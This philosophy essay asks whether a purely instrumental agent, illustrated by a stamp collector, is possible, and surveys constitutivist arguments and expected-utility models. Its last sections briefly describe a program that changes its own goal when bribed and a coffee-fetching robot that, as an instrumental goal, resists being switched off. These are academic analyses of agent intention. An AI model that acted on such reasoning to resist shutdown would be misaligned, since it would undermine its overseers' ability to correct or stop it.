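Bukoski accuses Smith of using "ideal agent" in two senses. In one sense, an ideal agent is excellent by the standards of agency. In the other, it is ideally placed to judge what is desirable, and Smith's earlier work ties our reasons only to the desires of this second sort of agent. Lindeman replies that the second sort must have any desire that the first needs in order to function. Without a desire to protect its own thinking, an agent might undermine its ability to form true beliefs about what is desirable. It would then need luck to get them right, and an ideally placed judge doesn't depend on luck. This is a good answer for desires that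 protect the agent's own judgment, but it covers a desire to protect other people only if Smith can show that an ideal agent needs one.

Bukoski also asks why an ideal agent should preserve its capacities, since a good missile destroys itself when it hits its target. Lindeman answers that anything with a function has to last until it has done its work. The missile's guidance system has done its work when the missile reaches the target, but an agent's work has no such endpoint. She relies on Kieran Setiya's distinction between telic activities, which aim at their own completion, and atelic ones, which do not. Telling a joke is telic because it is complete at the punch line, while spending time with friends is atelic because one can stop doing it but never complete it. Lindeman thinks realising one's final desires is atelic, because such desires are for things like caring for a family or staying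 healthy.

The stamp collector is an awkward case for this reply. If its end is to *complete* the set, it has a target, as the missile does, and needs its capacities only until it mounts the last stamp. If its end is to *have* the complete set, it must keep protecting the album from damp and thieves. Lindeman could say that the function of agency is to realise whatever final desires an agent may come to have, so satisfying any one desire does not complete that function. But she would then need to explain why an agent that has satisfied its only desire is a poor agent rather than one that has finished.

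Bukoski's third objection is to Smith's move from one's future self to other people. An agent is identical with its future self but not with other people, and Smith has to show that this difference doesn't matter. Lindeman thinks Smith has an argument that avoids the problem. Agents depend on other people, as well as on their past selves, to help them and to leave them alone. An agent that damages someone else's capacities might one day need that person. In principle it might need anyone, so only an agent that wants to help everyone and interfere with no one has done all it can to stay ideal.

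This argument gives the collector some reason for caution, since a dealer it ruins today may turn out to be the only person who can spot a certain forgery. But an agent might also need to harm somebody to keep its capacities, for example to get the only dose of a medicine. If the mere possibility of needing people counts, so does the possibility of needing to harm them, and a general desire not to interfere would sometimes make the agent less secure. The argument also makes the owner's life matter because the collector might need him. The collector has the same kind of reason to keep a spare key, and this hardly explains why killing the owner is wrong.

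### Robustness and the ideal community

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, rebuilt the argument around robustness. He describes an ideal agent as one that reliably does what it has most reason to do, and would go on doing so if circumstances changed. He then compares two accounts of those reasons. On the Humean account, they depend on the agent's own desires, once these are coherent and the agent knows what will satisfy them. Such an agent succeeds only if its later self doesn't undo its work and other people either share its aims, are too weak to stop it or live too far away to do so. On Smith's account, everyone has reason to help and not interfere, and ideal agents live among other ideal agents. Even if one of them lost the desire not to interfere, it could still recognise that it ought not to, and use self-control. All of them would therefore do what they have reason to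 do more reliably than Humean agents would.

Smith concludes that his account is better, other things being equal. But reliability alone can't show that a theory has identified the right reasons. If agents had reason only to breathe, they would very reliably do what they had reason to do. Smith would reject a theory like that because he requires the better theory to explain at least as much as its rival. The Humean can reply that Smith's agents, like the breathing ones, succeed more often partly because he has changed what counts as success. A collector among ideal neighbours is safer from interference, but it must also go without the last stamp if the owner won't sell.

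"Agent" also may not fix a standard in the way "burglar" does. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, discusses Elijah Millgram's comparison of agency with computer programming. Programmers invented new styles to solve design problems, and anyone who thought that programs must by nature be written in COBOL would misunderstand what a program is. Walden concludes that agency, like art, is an essentially contested kind. If so, Smith may be describing one good design among several. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is Aristotelianism in new terminology. That description fits Smith's appeal to the function of agents, and Aristotelians also have to defend their account of that function.

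### What would the derived morality require?

If the argument works, an agent would have two basic duties that can conflict. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, gives the example of someone who decides to take a drug that may impair her reasoning. Stopping her would protect her capacities but interfere with her present use of them. Many ordinary choices raise the same conflict. Davis admits that he would know the world better if he studied econometrics, and that he has a very strong desire not to spend his summers doing so, yet nobody should force him to study it.

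Davis argues that not interfering is more important than helping. On the weaker version of his view, there is a presumption against interfering when the two conflict. On the stronger version, we must never interfere, but we have to help only sometimes. Part of his argument is that conflicting duties would make an ideal agent's mind less coherent. An agent that intended to fulfil both would have intentions it could not carry out together, and one that chose between them arbitrarily might fulfil fewer duties in the long run. Smith derived both duties from coherence, so he has a reason to rank them.

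On Smith's own later, looser view, an ideal agent weighs the two desires against each other and against whatever else it happens to want. He concedes that his argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons extremely vague, a problem he connects with Bukoski. He thinks people can make them more precise by agreeing on social rules or by further moral reasoning from the results of his argument. The collector could not learn from the argument alone whether it may outbid a man who will be miserable without the stamp. Davis's ranking suggests that it may, if fair bidding isn't interference. The ranking doesn't define interference, though killing the owner would count on any reading.

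### Street: a coherent agent may value anything

Sharon Street thinks that no argument of this kind can succeed. She is a constructivist, so she holds that the correctness of judgments about what to do depends on "what we believe, or desire, or choose" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*) and not on an independent normative reality. In her Humean version, an agent's reasons are whatever follows from its own values, given the facts, and nothing in agency determines which values it starts with. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted above all to torture people would have most reason to torture them, and that a perfectly coherent stamp collector would have most reason to kill for the last stamp.

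Street objects to Kantian claims of the form "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity", which she reads in two ways. The claim may state a substantive truth about what people have reason to value, but then the Kantian has assumed the sort of independent normative fact that constructivists want to avoid. Or it may state a conceptual truth, like the truth that a parent must have a child. In that case, someone who doesn't value her humanity has made no mistake and just isn't an agent, as a childless woman isn't a parent.

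A Kantian can answer Street with the instrumental principle, which she accepts. People can usually escape its demands by giving up an end, but some things are necessary means to *every* end. An agent has reason to secure these whatever it wants, so the reason is categorical even though it is instrumental. From the agent's point of view, this reason is also more than a truth about the word "agent", because it gives anyone with ends grounds to act. If Street rejected the principle, she would lose the one norm on which her theory relies.

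This reply fits the collector well, since it has reason to stay alive and free for as long as it collects. Leffler's *A Reason to Know* (2023) defends the related claim that even theories which base all reasons on desires must accept a categorical reason to know our surroundings. The collector also has this reason, and acts on it whenever it studies forgeries.

But the reasons derived this way are limited. Someone who intends to kill himself has reason to stay alive only until he has done it. Kantians can add further necessary means, such as some freedom from other people's power, but these are still things the agent itself needs. The owner's life is not a necessary means to every end, and in the case of the last stamp, his death is the necessary means to the collector's only end. To protect him, the Kantian needs a separate argument that such reasons extend from one agent to another. Gewirth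 offers one in his last two steps, but it extends a right, and so far the collector has only a need. If the collector universalises that need, it concludes only that the owner also needs to stay alive, which it already knew.

Street's view therefore remains unrefuted on the point that matters most for the collector. Her position rests largely on the failure of the arguments Kantians have given, and she has not shown that no further argument could succeed.

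### Owing something to someone

Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, doubts that determinate norms follow from agency, and adds that even if they did, a theory of individual agency would misdescribe morality. Suppose a woman promises herself that she will smile at strangers more often. If she scowls at one, she breaks her promise but doesn't wrong him, because she owes the promise to herself. Much of morality instead concerns what we owe to other people. If she lies to the stranger, she wrongs him, and he is entitled to complain.

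Samuel directs this objection mainly at Korsgaard, but it applies to Smith's argument as well. Smith's ideal agent cares about other people because its own psychology would otherwise be less coherent or its success less secure. In this argument, the owner's murder matters because it would reveal a flaw in the collector. Smith can reply that the ideal agent desires other people's freedom for its own sake, whatever explains that desire. This reply explains how the agent can leave the owner alone without thinking about its own coherence, but not why the owner, in particular, has a claim against the collector.

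Following Fichte and Hegel, Samuel proposes instead that agents become agents only by recognising one another. An agent therefore already stands in such relations with actual people, and does not discover its duties to others only later. He thinks the most promising version draws the content of morality from concrete forms of social life. On this view, a collector that has only ever treated people as sources of stamps might not be an agent. This would make relations with other people part of what agency is, where the argument needs them, but it would give up deriving morality from instrumental agency, because planning alone would no longer make the collector an agent.

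### Can the derived norm guide the collector?

Even if Gewirth or Smith has proved, despite these objections, that the collector ought not to kill the owner, we can still ask whether that norm guides the collector or only grades the collector. A norm *guides* an agent if the agent can do what it requires because the norm requires it. A norm only *grades* an agent if others can measure the agent by it but the agent cannot respond to it. A critic's low score only grades a wine, because the wine cannot respond to it, but the score can guide the winemaker next year.

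The collector could read Gewirth's proof, find no mistake, and come to believe that the owner has a right to his life. It might even want to avoid contradictions, since contradictory beliefs about auctions would make it miss some of them. But "he has a right to his life" and "I am going to kill him" do not contradict each other. The belief would stop the collector only if respecting the right mattered more to it than the set, and it cannot come to care about the right because of an argument, since that would be adopting a final end for a reason.

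The collector could take account of the norm in other ways. If dealers refuse to sell to people who break it, the collector has a good reason to follow it while dealers are watching. The collector might also have had a second final desire from the beginning, never to interfere with anyone, which always overrode its desire for stamps. It would then behave much as Smith's ideal agent does, but by instinct, as a spider spins a web. If an illness removed the desire, no argument could restore it.

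Smith's remarks on responsibility imply that the original collector is not to blame for the murder. In the 2013 paper, he says that an agent is at fault for acting wrongly only if it had the capacity to recognise and respond to arguments like his, and the collector can recognise them but cannot respond. Whether it has a reason to spare the owner is less clear. In the later paper, Smith says that infants, kangaroos and sharks are agents, and that we can rank them as better or worse ones, but that they have no normative reasons because they cannot form the belief that they are open to criticism. The collector can form that belief, since it knows what people would say about the murder.

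Smith's account of self-control shows how little the collector would need to respond to its belief about what it has reason to do. He imagines an agent that pinches itself whenever it believes it has most reason to do one thing but more strongly desires to do another. The pain changes its desires, and it does what it believes it has most reason to do. Smith allows that the pinch might be a reflex and still count as self-control. If the collector had this reflex, its belief about the owner could make it give up the last stamp, and it would no longer be purely instrumental. So the agents that Smith's norm can guide already have a simple form of the capacity that the collector lacks.

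How much this matters depends on what it takes for a norm to "hold". If it is enough that we can correctly evaluate an agent by the norm, a successful derivation would refute the second premise of the argument from possibility, and the collector would be a bad agent because it kills. But the ambitious constitutivist wanted moral norms to put pressure on agents to comply. A norm that we can only use to evaluate the collector is categorical, because it applies whatever the collector wants, but it puts no pressure on the collector to comply.

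## 2018 to 2026: can an agent identify means without a view of what makes its end good?

Most of the philosophers discussed so far grant that the stamp collector can work out which actions would complete its set. Rory O'Connell denies that an agent could do even this without any idea of what made its end good. O'Connell points out in a 2023 chapter that earlier arguments against purely instrumental agents were about what it takes for an agent to have reasons for taking means, or for the instrumental principle to apply to it. O'Connell asks the more basic question of how an agent can tell what would be a means to its end.

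### Making jeans and breaking eggs

On the usual view, an agent identifies means by finding out about causes. A stamp collector can look up a night train to an auction without any opinion on whether stamps are worth collecting. O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, calls this the "Theoretical Conception" and argues that it can't explain how agents identify means. On his preferred "Practical Conception", an agent's reasons for acting help determine what it is thinking when it thinks that one action is a means to another. He concludes that agents must see their final ends as intrinsically good to work out how to achieve them.

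The last chapter of his dissertation, *The Efficacy of the Good* (2018), defends a similar view with examples. Anyone who knows what jeans are can recognize a pair. But someone choosing denim to make a pair needs to know what the jeans are for. Plain blue denim won't do if he wants to win *Project Runway*, a television contest for fashion designers. It may be just right for a friend who likes simple clothes and thinks of himself as a bit of a cowboy, while an aspiring Elvis impersonator may need a different material. "Making a pair of jeans" describes all these projects, but the right material for one would be wrong for another.

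The same question arises about the further end. If the jeans are a gift, the maker needs to know why he is giving one, because not every gift suits every occasion. O'Connell's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To identify means to an end, an agent must know what would count as achieving it.
2. To know this, the agent must know why it is pursuing the end.
3. If it is pursuing the end for the sake of a further end, the same is true of the further end.
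4. So the series must stop at an end that the agent sees as good in itself.
5. So an agent that does not see any end as good in itself cannot identify means to anything.

O'Connell thinks the series stops at ends like being a good friend, which no single action completes. A man who has given his friend a present, for example, hasn't finished being a friend.

O'Connell also applies the argument to knowledge of causes. A cook wants to break some eggs, knows that hitting them on the side of a bowl will break them, and hits them. John McDowell has described beliefs like the cook's as ordinary theoretical knowledge of what brings about what. O'Connell objects that what counts as breaking the eggs depends on the cook's purpose. The cook may need to keep the yolks whole, or to make no noise because the breakfast is a surprise for his partner in the next room. O'Connell infers that if the belief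 were purely theoretical, "breaking eggs" would mean one thing in the cook's end and another in his belief, and he would be equivocating when he reasoned from one to the other.

McDowell's view can survive this objection. The cook's end is really to open the eggs quietly without breaking the yolks, and whether a gentle tap will do this is still a question about eggs. His purpose determines only which causal question he needs to ask. O'Connell's argument is stronger as a point about where the extra requirements come from, since the cook did not get them from the words "break some eggs".

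### An evening with a friend

Suppose Ruth wants to spend Friday evening with her friend Daniel. They could see a film, join six other people for dinner, or pack boxes for his move. Ruth knows when the film starts, how noisy the restaurant is and how many boxes there are. She can't tell from these facts which plan would give her the evening she wants.

To decide, she has to think about why she wants to see Daniel. If she misses their conversations, the film is a poor choice because they couldn't talk during it, while packing would give them hours to talk. If he has just lost his job and wants to stop thinking about it, the film may be better. If she only wants to keep a promise to spend an evening with him, any of the plans might do if he is happy with it. In each case she would say that she wants to spend the evening with Daniel, and the facts about the film, the restaurant and the boxes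 are the same.

Ruth can also ask why she misses their conversations. Perhaps Daniel is the one person who tells her when she is wrong. That would rule out the dinner, because he is too polite to do it in front of others. Or perhaps he just makes her laugh, and the dinner would be fine. Either answer would help her work out which evenings would count. O'Connell's argument is most convincing in cases like this one, which resembles Williams's example of friends deciding what would make an evening entertaining.

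An instrumentalist can reply that Ruth wanted a frank conversation all along, and that "an evening with Daniel" was a loose description of that desire. She could discover this, as Fehige suggests, by calmly picturing each evening and noticing which one pleased her. She would then choose the packing without judging that frankness was good.

The two descriptions differ when her imagination misleads her. Suppose she is tired on Thursday, and imagining the film pleases her most. She might still think a long talk would be the better evening. If she can correct herself like this, she is doing more than consulting her desires. But an agent that could only consult its desires would still accept some evenings and reject others, so it could identify means, though it might choose badly.

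### Can desire settle what counts?

O'Connell denies that desire can do this. He considers four agents without a conception of the good, each more sophisticated than the last, and argues that none of them could reason about means.

The simplest agent, which O'Connell takes from Michael Thompson's theory of action, explains what it does only by some larger action. It is breaking eggs because it is making an omelette, but it can't say why it is making one. O'Connell thinks it therefore can't know what would count as making one. He points out that people who follow orders without knowing the reasons, who seem to act like this, still assume a good deal about what the reasons might be. Soldiers ordered to the top of a hill without explanation know that they should all get there with their equipment and shouldn't cartwheel up.

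A Humean agent also has desires. O'Connell replies that being told you really want to eat a sandwich doesn't help if you don't know what eating one would involve.

The other two agents come from Stephen Engstrom's work on Kant. One acts on the expectation of pleasure. An apple looks delicious to it, but O'Connell asks whether the agent should try to get this apple or as many apples as possible, and whether a poisoned one would do. He thinks giving the agent a further desire to avoid stomach ache would not help, because the same questions arise about that desire.

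Engstrom's more sophisticated agent has a conception of all its desires taken together. This conception might favour gentle pleasures over intense ones that lead to an early death. O'Connell says this would be a view about how to live, so the agent would no longer be merely instrumental. If the conception contains no such view, it leaves each desire as indeterminate as before.

O'Connell's treatment of desire is hard to accept. A desire can be quite specific before anyone judges that its object is good. A baby that wants milk will spit out water. A desire may also leave some questions open because the agent doesn't care about the answers. If an agent reaches for either of two apples with equal readiness, and either one satisfies it, that is good evidence that the agent is indifferent between them, although O'Connell says that desire doesn't show even this.

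O'Connell could reply that these facts only let us predict what the agent will do and don't set a standard it could fail to meet. Korsgaard made much the same objection to Hume. An instrumentalist can again answer by appealing to a lasting aim. If the baby's father wants to give the baby milk and picks up the water by mistake, he has failed by the standard of his own aim, whether or not he has thought about what makes milk good.

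### An end that is already exact

So far, the collector's "complete set" has been vague in places, for example about misprints. Suppose instead that its end is exact. The collector wants to own a genuine copy, in any condition, of each of the 214 stamps listed in a catalogue, and it has 213.

The collector can easily answer Ruth's question. A torn copy of the last stamp would count, because its condition doesn't matter, but a perfect forgery or a borrowed copy would not. The collector can work this out without asking why it wants the set, whereas Ruth had to think about her reasons before she could tell which evenings would count.

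O'Connell's example supports this result. He grants that people who know what jeans are can recognise a pair without considering any purpose. Experts likewise decide whether something is "a genuine copy of number 214" by examining its paper, ink and perforations. O'Connell would object that an end is not an object of theoretical knowledge, because the agent has to bring it about. But an agent can try to bring about something that it would recognise without considering any purpose.

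The collector does need to think about purposes when it plans intermediate steps. "Go to Vienna" leaves open when to arrive and how much money to bring, so the collector considers what the trip is for and plans to arrive before the sale with enough money to win. The person making jeans reasons in the same way. But the series of questions can stop at the set because the set is exactly specified, and the collector does not also have to see it as good. Seeing an end as good may not be enough to stop the series anyway. Being a good friend is a vaguer end than giving Daniel a present, and someone who values friendship still needs judgment to choose a present.

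One could reply that no description is perfectly exact. Suppose a restorer has repaired a stamp with a fragment of another copy, and the catalogue doesn't settle whether the result is genuine. The collector could decide this the same way it would decide the question about misprints, or look for an undamaged copy. There are borderline cases of jeans too, and people can still sort clothes.

Side effects raise another difficulty. Anscombe imagined someone who burns down a house to roast a pig. This is mad because people have other ends that the fire would frustrate. O'Connell argues that we can't explain their restraint by saying they have a further end of keeping their ends in harmony, because they would then need another end to harmonise that one with the rest, and so on. He concludes that each of a person's final ends already includes fitting with the others, so if someone gained health by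 wronging a neighbour, it would not be the health they were pursuing.

The collector has only one final end, so it has no others to reconcile with it. If burning down its house would get it the last stamp, and the album were safe elsewhere, it would burn down the house unless it needed a home to finish the set. This is a terrible way to make decisions, but the result is determinate. The same would be true of an agent with a utility function that ranked every possible outcome.

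O'Connell's argument therefore does not rule out purely instrumental agents with exact ends. It does show that one with a vague end has fewer ways to make that end precise than a person has. Most human ends are vague, so O'Connell may be right about how people usually identify means even if his claim does not hold for every possible agent.

Like Korsgaard's argument, O'Connell's also has difficulty excluding a collector that sees the set as good and cannot doubt it. That collector already has the conception of its final end that O'Connell requires. To exclude it, he would have to show that anyone who sees something as good must be able to reconsider whether it is.

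### Reasoning towards a bad end

In the dissertation, O'Connell makes the stronger claim that an end must actually be good for an agent to reason properly about means to it. On this view, an excellent reasoner cannot have bad ends. A murderer may believe that some methods are right for his purpose, but O'Connell thinks such a murderer is confused.

O'Connell begins with someone who kicks a stone for no reason. He thinks there is no answer to how far the stone should go, or to whether it matters if it is stuck in the ground, so the kick only appears to have standards of success. He says the same about bad actions, except that the agent mistakenly thinks they have a point. Suppose two people break into the same car by the same method, one to steal a wallet and the other to resuscitate the owner. O'Connell denies that they reason equally well about how to get in.

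Anscombe took the opposite view. Like Sobel after her, she compared a bad end to a false premise, which doesn't make the reasoning invalid.

Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, explains the account behind this comparison using one of Anscombe's examples. A farmer who wants a cow learns that the Hereford market has good Jersey cows, so she goes there. Her desire gives her the objective she uses this fact to pursue, but it is not one of her premises. Someone who wanted to ruin the farm might take the same fact as a reason to stay away. The farmer's reasoning is valid if, supposing that her objective is good and her belief about the market is true, going to Hereford would be good.

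O'Connell thinks the comparison fails because a false belief about the market could have been true, whereas a theft could not have been good. Picking up an apple might be fine if it were mine, but that would be a different action from stealing yours. O'Connell therefore compares a bad end to a contradiction, from which he thinks nobody can make a genuine inference.

But mathematicians often reason validly from assumptions that could not be true. To prove that the square root of two is not a fraction, they suppose that it is and derive a contradiction. The proof works only if each step is valid. So even if a bad end could not have been good, reasoning about how to achieve it may still be valid.

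Ordinary cases also favour Anscombe. A poisoner who puts sugar in his victim's tea because he thinks it is arsenic has made a mistake about means, and a detective can see the mistake as well as he can. O'Connell would say that the killing only resembles other actions that have real standards of success, since some killings are justified. But wherever this standard comes from, the poisoner can use it to judge that arsenic would have worked and sugar would not, and that is all he needs to reason about means.

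Small agrees with the later Anscombe that practical reasoning is practical because of the use people make of it. Like O'Connell, he also denies that beliefs about means are purely theoretical. He holds that the conditional premises of practical reasoning are themselves practical thoughts, and that perception, skill and the first person are internal to such reasoning. For example, "if I raise my hand now, I'll win" may draw on the collector's sense of when a rival is about to give up. But the collector could have this skill without any view about why stamps are worth having.

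### Theories that take ends as given

Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) gives an account of vague ends without assessing whether they are good. In his summary of the book in *Philosophical Inquiries* (2023), he separates the question of which ends to pursue from how to pursue them coherently and efficiently. A man intent on erecting a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in his backyard may be foolish, but a theory of instrumental rationality doesn't evaluate his choice of end. Like O'Connell, Tenenbaum rejects theories that start from preferences. He starts from actions already under way, as when someone making a cake makes the batter.

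Most such actions have indeterminate ends. Someone who starts writing a book may not have decided how long or how good it has to be. Tenenbaum thinks she can still pursue this end rationally by taking sufficient means to some acceptable version of it. He adds that a theory of instrumental rationality should not tell people what to care about, and so should allow indeterminate ends.

This makes O'Connell's first step less plausible, because people can start on a project before they know exactly what would count as completing it. O'Connell could ask what makes one version of the book acceptable and another not. If the answer depends on why the author is writing the book, she needs the kind of understanding he describes, even if Tenenbaum's theory doesn't try to explain it.

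On Tenenbaum's theory, the collector can also fail by procrastinating. It aims to complete an exact set of stamps, but not by any particular date. On any given evening, it can listen to the radio instead of writing to dealers without making much difference, but if it keeps doing this, it may still not have completed the set after thirty years. Tenenbaum holds that an agent's rationality over a long period doesn't depend only on its rationality at each moment. The collector could therefore be irrational over the thirty years without acting irrationally on any particular evening, and we can say this without assuming that stamps are worth collecting.

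In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero objects that Tenenbaum's starting point is too narrow. A man who has decided to swim in a race tomorrow knows that he must register online and that registration is about to close, but he doesn't intend to register. He is irrational, even though he hasn't started to do anything about the race. Tenenbaum suggests that an action can begin with a gap, so that someone who intends to paint a fence has already begun in a minimal sense. Brunero replies that a gap needs some action around it, and the swimmer may never do anything towards the race. The objection seems right, but Tenenbaum could meet it by counting intentions as well as actions among his starting points.

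Brunero also disputes Tenenbaum's claim that an agent is irrational if it knowingly fails to pursue sufficient means to an end it is pursuing. Sufficient means are even more central in Fix's *The Instrumental Rule* (2020). Fix thinks the rule tells people to take means that actually suffice for their ends, whereas most philosophers assume it tells them to intend means they believe are necessary. If the collector buys a convincing forgery of the last stamp, it may have done everything it believed necessary, but it has not followed Fix's rule. The purchase fails because the stamp is not genuine, whatever the value of the set. Ruth's case is different, because nothing counts as sufficient for the right evening with Daniel until something settles what the right evening would be. O'Connell offers one explanation of how people settle this.

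Sylvan notes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that philosophers who accept coherence requirements rarely deny that means-end coherence is one of them. His own doubts about instrumental rationality don't help O'Connell, because they concern how to explain the norms of practical rationality, not how agents identify means.

### Ends that people understand better by pursuing them

O'Connell thinks Ruth's idea of what is good about friendship helps her choose how to spend the evening. But the evening might also change her idea of friendship. Mylonaki (2018), in *Instrumental Normativity and the Practicable Good*, develops an account of ends that allows for this.

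She starts by distinguishing two kinds of end. A woman who walks to the store gets closer with every step and has finished when she arrives. If she cycles for her health, she never finishes being healthy. Many philosophers influenced by Anscombe infer that cycling only *manifests* the pursuit of health and isn't a means that gradually brings it about. O'Connell similarly says that particular actions manifest our final ends.

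Mylonaki argues that an action can do both. She takes from Iris Murdoch the idea of a good whose nature depends on the activity of pursuing it. One of her examples is sharing one's life with another person. Two people who decide to do this don't know at the start everything it will involve, and how they live together helps determine it.

Suppose that Ruth helps Daniel pack only because he needs the help. They hardly speak, and to her surprise it is their best evening in months. She had thought that good company meant good conversation, and now she sees that it can also mean working side by side. Next time she will consider evenings that she would once have rejected. O'Connell can allow that people's conceptions of their ends improve, but the example suggests that a person can find a good means before she fully understands what makes her end good.

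Like Valaris, Mylonaki separates the standard for taking means from the standards for choosing ends. She can therefore criticise a capitalist for failing to exploit his workers, given his aim, and still hold that he ought not to exploit anyone. O'Connell's dissertation makes this kind of criticism difficult.

The collector with the list of 214 stamps cannot learn about its end as Ruth does. It might help a rival sort his duplicates, hoping to find the last stamp, and enjoy the company. A human collector might conclude from this that the hobby was partly about the people she met through it. The instrumental collector could learn that the rival has no copy of number 214, and perhaps that it likes company, but it could not treat its enjoyment as a reason to want anything from collecting beyond the stamps on its list.

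## The expected-utility maximiser: is it a purely instrumental agent?

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has a model that looks like an exact version of the stamp collector. An expected-utility maximiser has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and add up the results:

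EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does action a, and U(o) is the utility of o. Suppose the collector's utility function counts the stamps it brings home, and two auctions fall on the same day. In Lisbon it has a 50% chance of getting 6 stamps and otherwise gets none, so the expected utility of going there is 3. In Vienna it is certain to get 2, so it goes to Lisbon. News about the auctions can change the probabilities and therefore the choice, but no step in the procedure checks whether stamps are worth the utility the function assigns them.

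If an expected-utility maximiser is possible, a purely instrumental agent seems possible too. But there are two ways to understand a utility function, and on one of them the expected-utility model does not describe reasoning at all.

### A summary of preferences or a goal

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the model its modern foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They started from an agent's preferences among prospects, including gambles, and derived utilities from those preferences. In the usual modern statement, the preferences must meet four conditions:

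1. Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent (completeness).
2. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity).
3. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B (continuity).
4. If it prefers A to B, it still does so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third prospect (independence).

If an agent meets these conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that it always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. For example, suppose it prefers a rare stamp to a scarce one, and a scarce one to a common one. We give the rare stamp a utility of 1 and the common stamp 0. If the agent is indifferent between the scarce stamp and a gamble with a 70% chance of the rare one and a 30% chance of the common one, the scarce stamp has a utility of 0.7.

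On this reading, the 0.7 only summarises what the agent prefers. The retired teacher, who can assess her hobby, might meet all four conditions on any given evening. If she later decides that stamps have taken up too much of her life, a different utility function will represent her new preferences, and the theorem does not restrict why they changed. A table that listed a choice for every possible menu could also meet the conditions, although it has no beliefs and does not look for means. So a maximiser in this sense may be a purely instrumental agent, a person who chooses her ends for reasons, or not an agent at all.

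The doctrine of revealed preference, which Hubin criticised, goes further and equates preferences with choices. Hoffmann (2009), in *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations*, points out that this removes the difference between means and ends, but argues that anyone who uses utility to explain behaviour as *rational action* restores the difference and assumes the instrumental principle. This seems right. If we say the collector went to Lisbon because it expected more stamps there, we describe a goal and a belief about how to achieve it, not just a pattern in its choices.

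On the other reading, the agent reasons from a goal. A program might store a utility function, estimate what each action would lead to, and compare the results. If it multiplies wrongly and goes to Vienna as a result, it fails by the standard of its own goal. An agent whose utilities we infer from its choices cannot fail in this way, which was Korsgaard's complaint about Hume. If we count the program's stored goal as a final end and its estimates as beliefs, then it forms beliefs about the means to that end and acts on them.

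Whether an expected-utility maximiser can assess its final end depends on what else it can do besides calculate. A charity director might use the expected-utility formula to divide a budget after thinking hard about how to weigh preventing blindness against a year of schooling. She assesses her utilities herself, since the formula takes them as given. A maximiser is purely instrumental only if the calculation is all the practical thinking it does.

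Whether a maximiser is purely instrumental is also easier to judge for some utility functions than for others. A program whose utility function simply counts stamps is easier to classify than one whose programmers gave it the goal of bringing about whatever is worth having. Suppose the second program starts out 80% confident that this means stamps and 20% confident that it means music, then reads a good argument, reverses these figures and switches from stamps to music. We could say that its final end never changed and that it only learned more about how to achieve it. But it did much the same thing as the retired teacher when she asks whether stamps are worth her time, so if it is still purely instrumental, perhaps she is too.

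### Stamps, coins and a bribe

Suppose this program can rewrite its own utility function. If it keeps its goal, it has a 90% chance of getting 100 stamps and otherwise gets none, so it can expect 90 on average. If it switches to valuing coins, it will spend its time on coins and get stamps only by accident, about 4 on average. The program compares these options using its current utility function, which gives coins no value, so it keeps its goal.

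Someone then guarantees the program 1,000 stamps if it switches its goal from stamps to coins. After switching, it would sell the stamps, so suppose a trust will hold them for it permanently. Switching gives 1,000 stamps and keeping the goal gives 90, so the program switches.

It does not accept every such offer. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the person will pay, and that otherwise it will get the usual 4 stamps. The expected number of stamps is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 4 = 53.8, and it keeps its goal. If the chance is 10%, the expected number is 103.6, and it switches. The program can therefore give up its final end after weighing evidence.

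The offer gives the program a reason to have coins as an end, but it doesn't show that coins are worth collecting. Similarly, a prize for admiring a bad painting gives a man some reason to try to admire it, but doesn't make the painting any better. Philosophers call considerations like the prize "reasons of the wrong kind". When we say that a purely instrumental agent cannot drop a final end in response to reasons against it, we have to mean reasons that bear on whether the end is worth pursuing. Otherwise the program would no longer count as purely instrumental once someone offered it enough stamps to change its end.

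Suppose that instead of an offer, the program receives an excellent argument that nobody should devote a life to stamps. It might follow every step and store the conclusion as true. It would still expect 90 stamps from keeping its goal and 4 from switching, so it would not switch. The argument could affect its choice only by changing those estimates, for example if it also persuaded the dealers to leave the trade.

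### Intending the means

When the program accepts the bribe, it becomes a coin collector as a means to getting stamps. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a causal definition of intention that makes this precise. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been at least as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If the program were guaranteed the 1,000 stamps anyway, keeping its goal would be at least as good for it, so it switches with the intention of getting the stamps.

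The definition separates intended outcomes from side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. When several outcomes together give an agent its reason to act, the definition picks out the smallest set of them that would make another action as good if they were going to happen anyway.

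This account of intention also covers instrumental goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. The robot could skip any of these steps if the result of that step were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues represent such cases as causal graphs and prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from the agent's decision through the outcome to the agent's utility.

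Researchers often don't know a system's utility function, so the paper adds a behavioural test in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system then acts differently. The test gives the same answers as the original definition if the system acts optimally under every change to its environment and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Other researchers had trained a program to play a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin right in front of the program, it still carried on to the end of the level, so by this test getting the coin was not enough of a reason for what it did.

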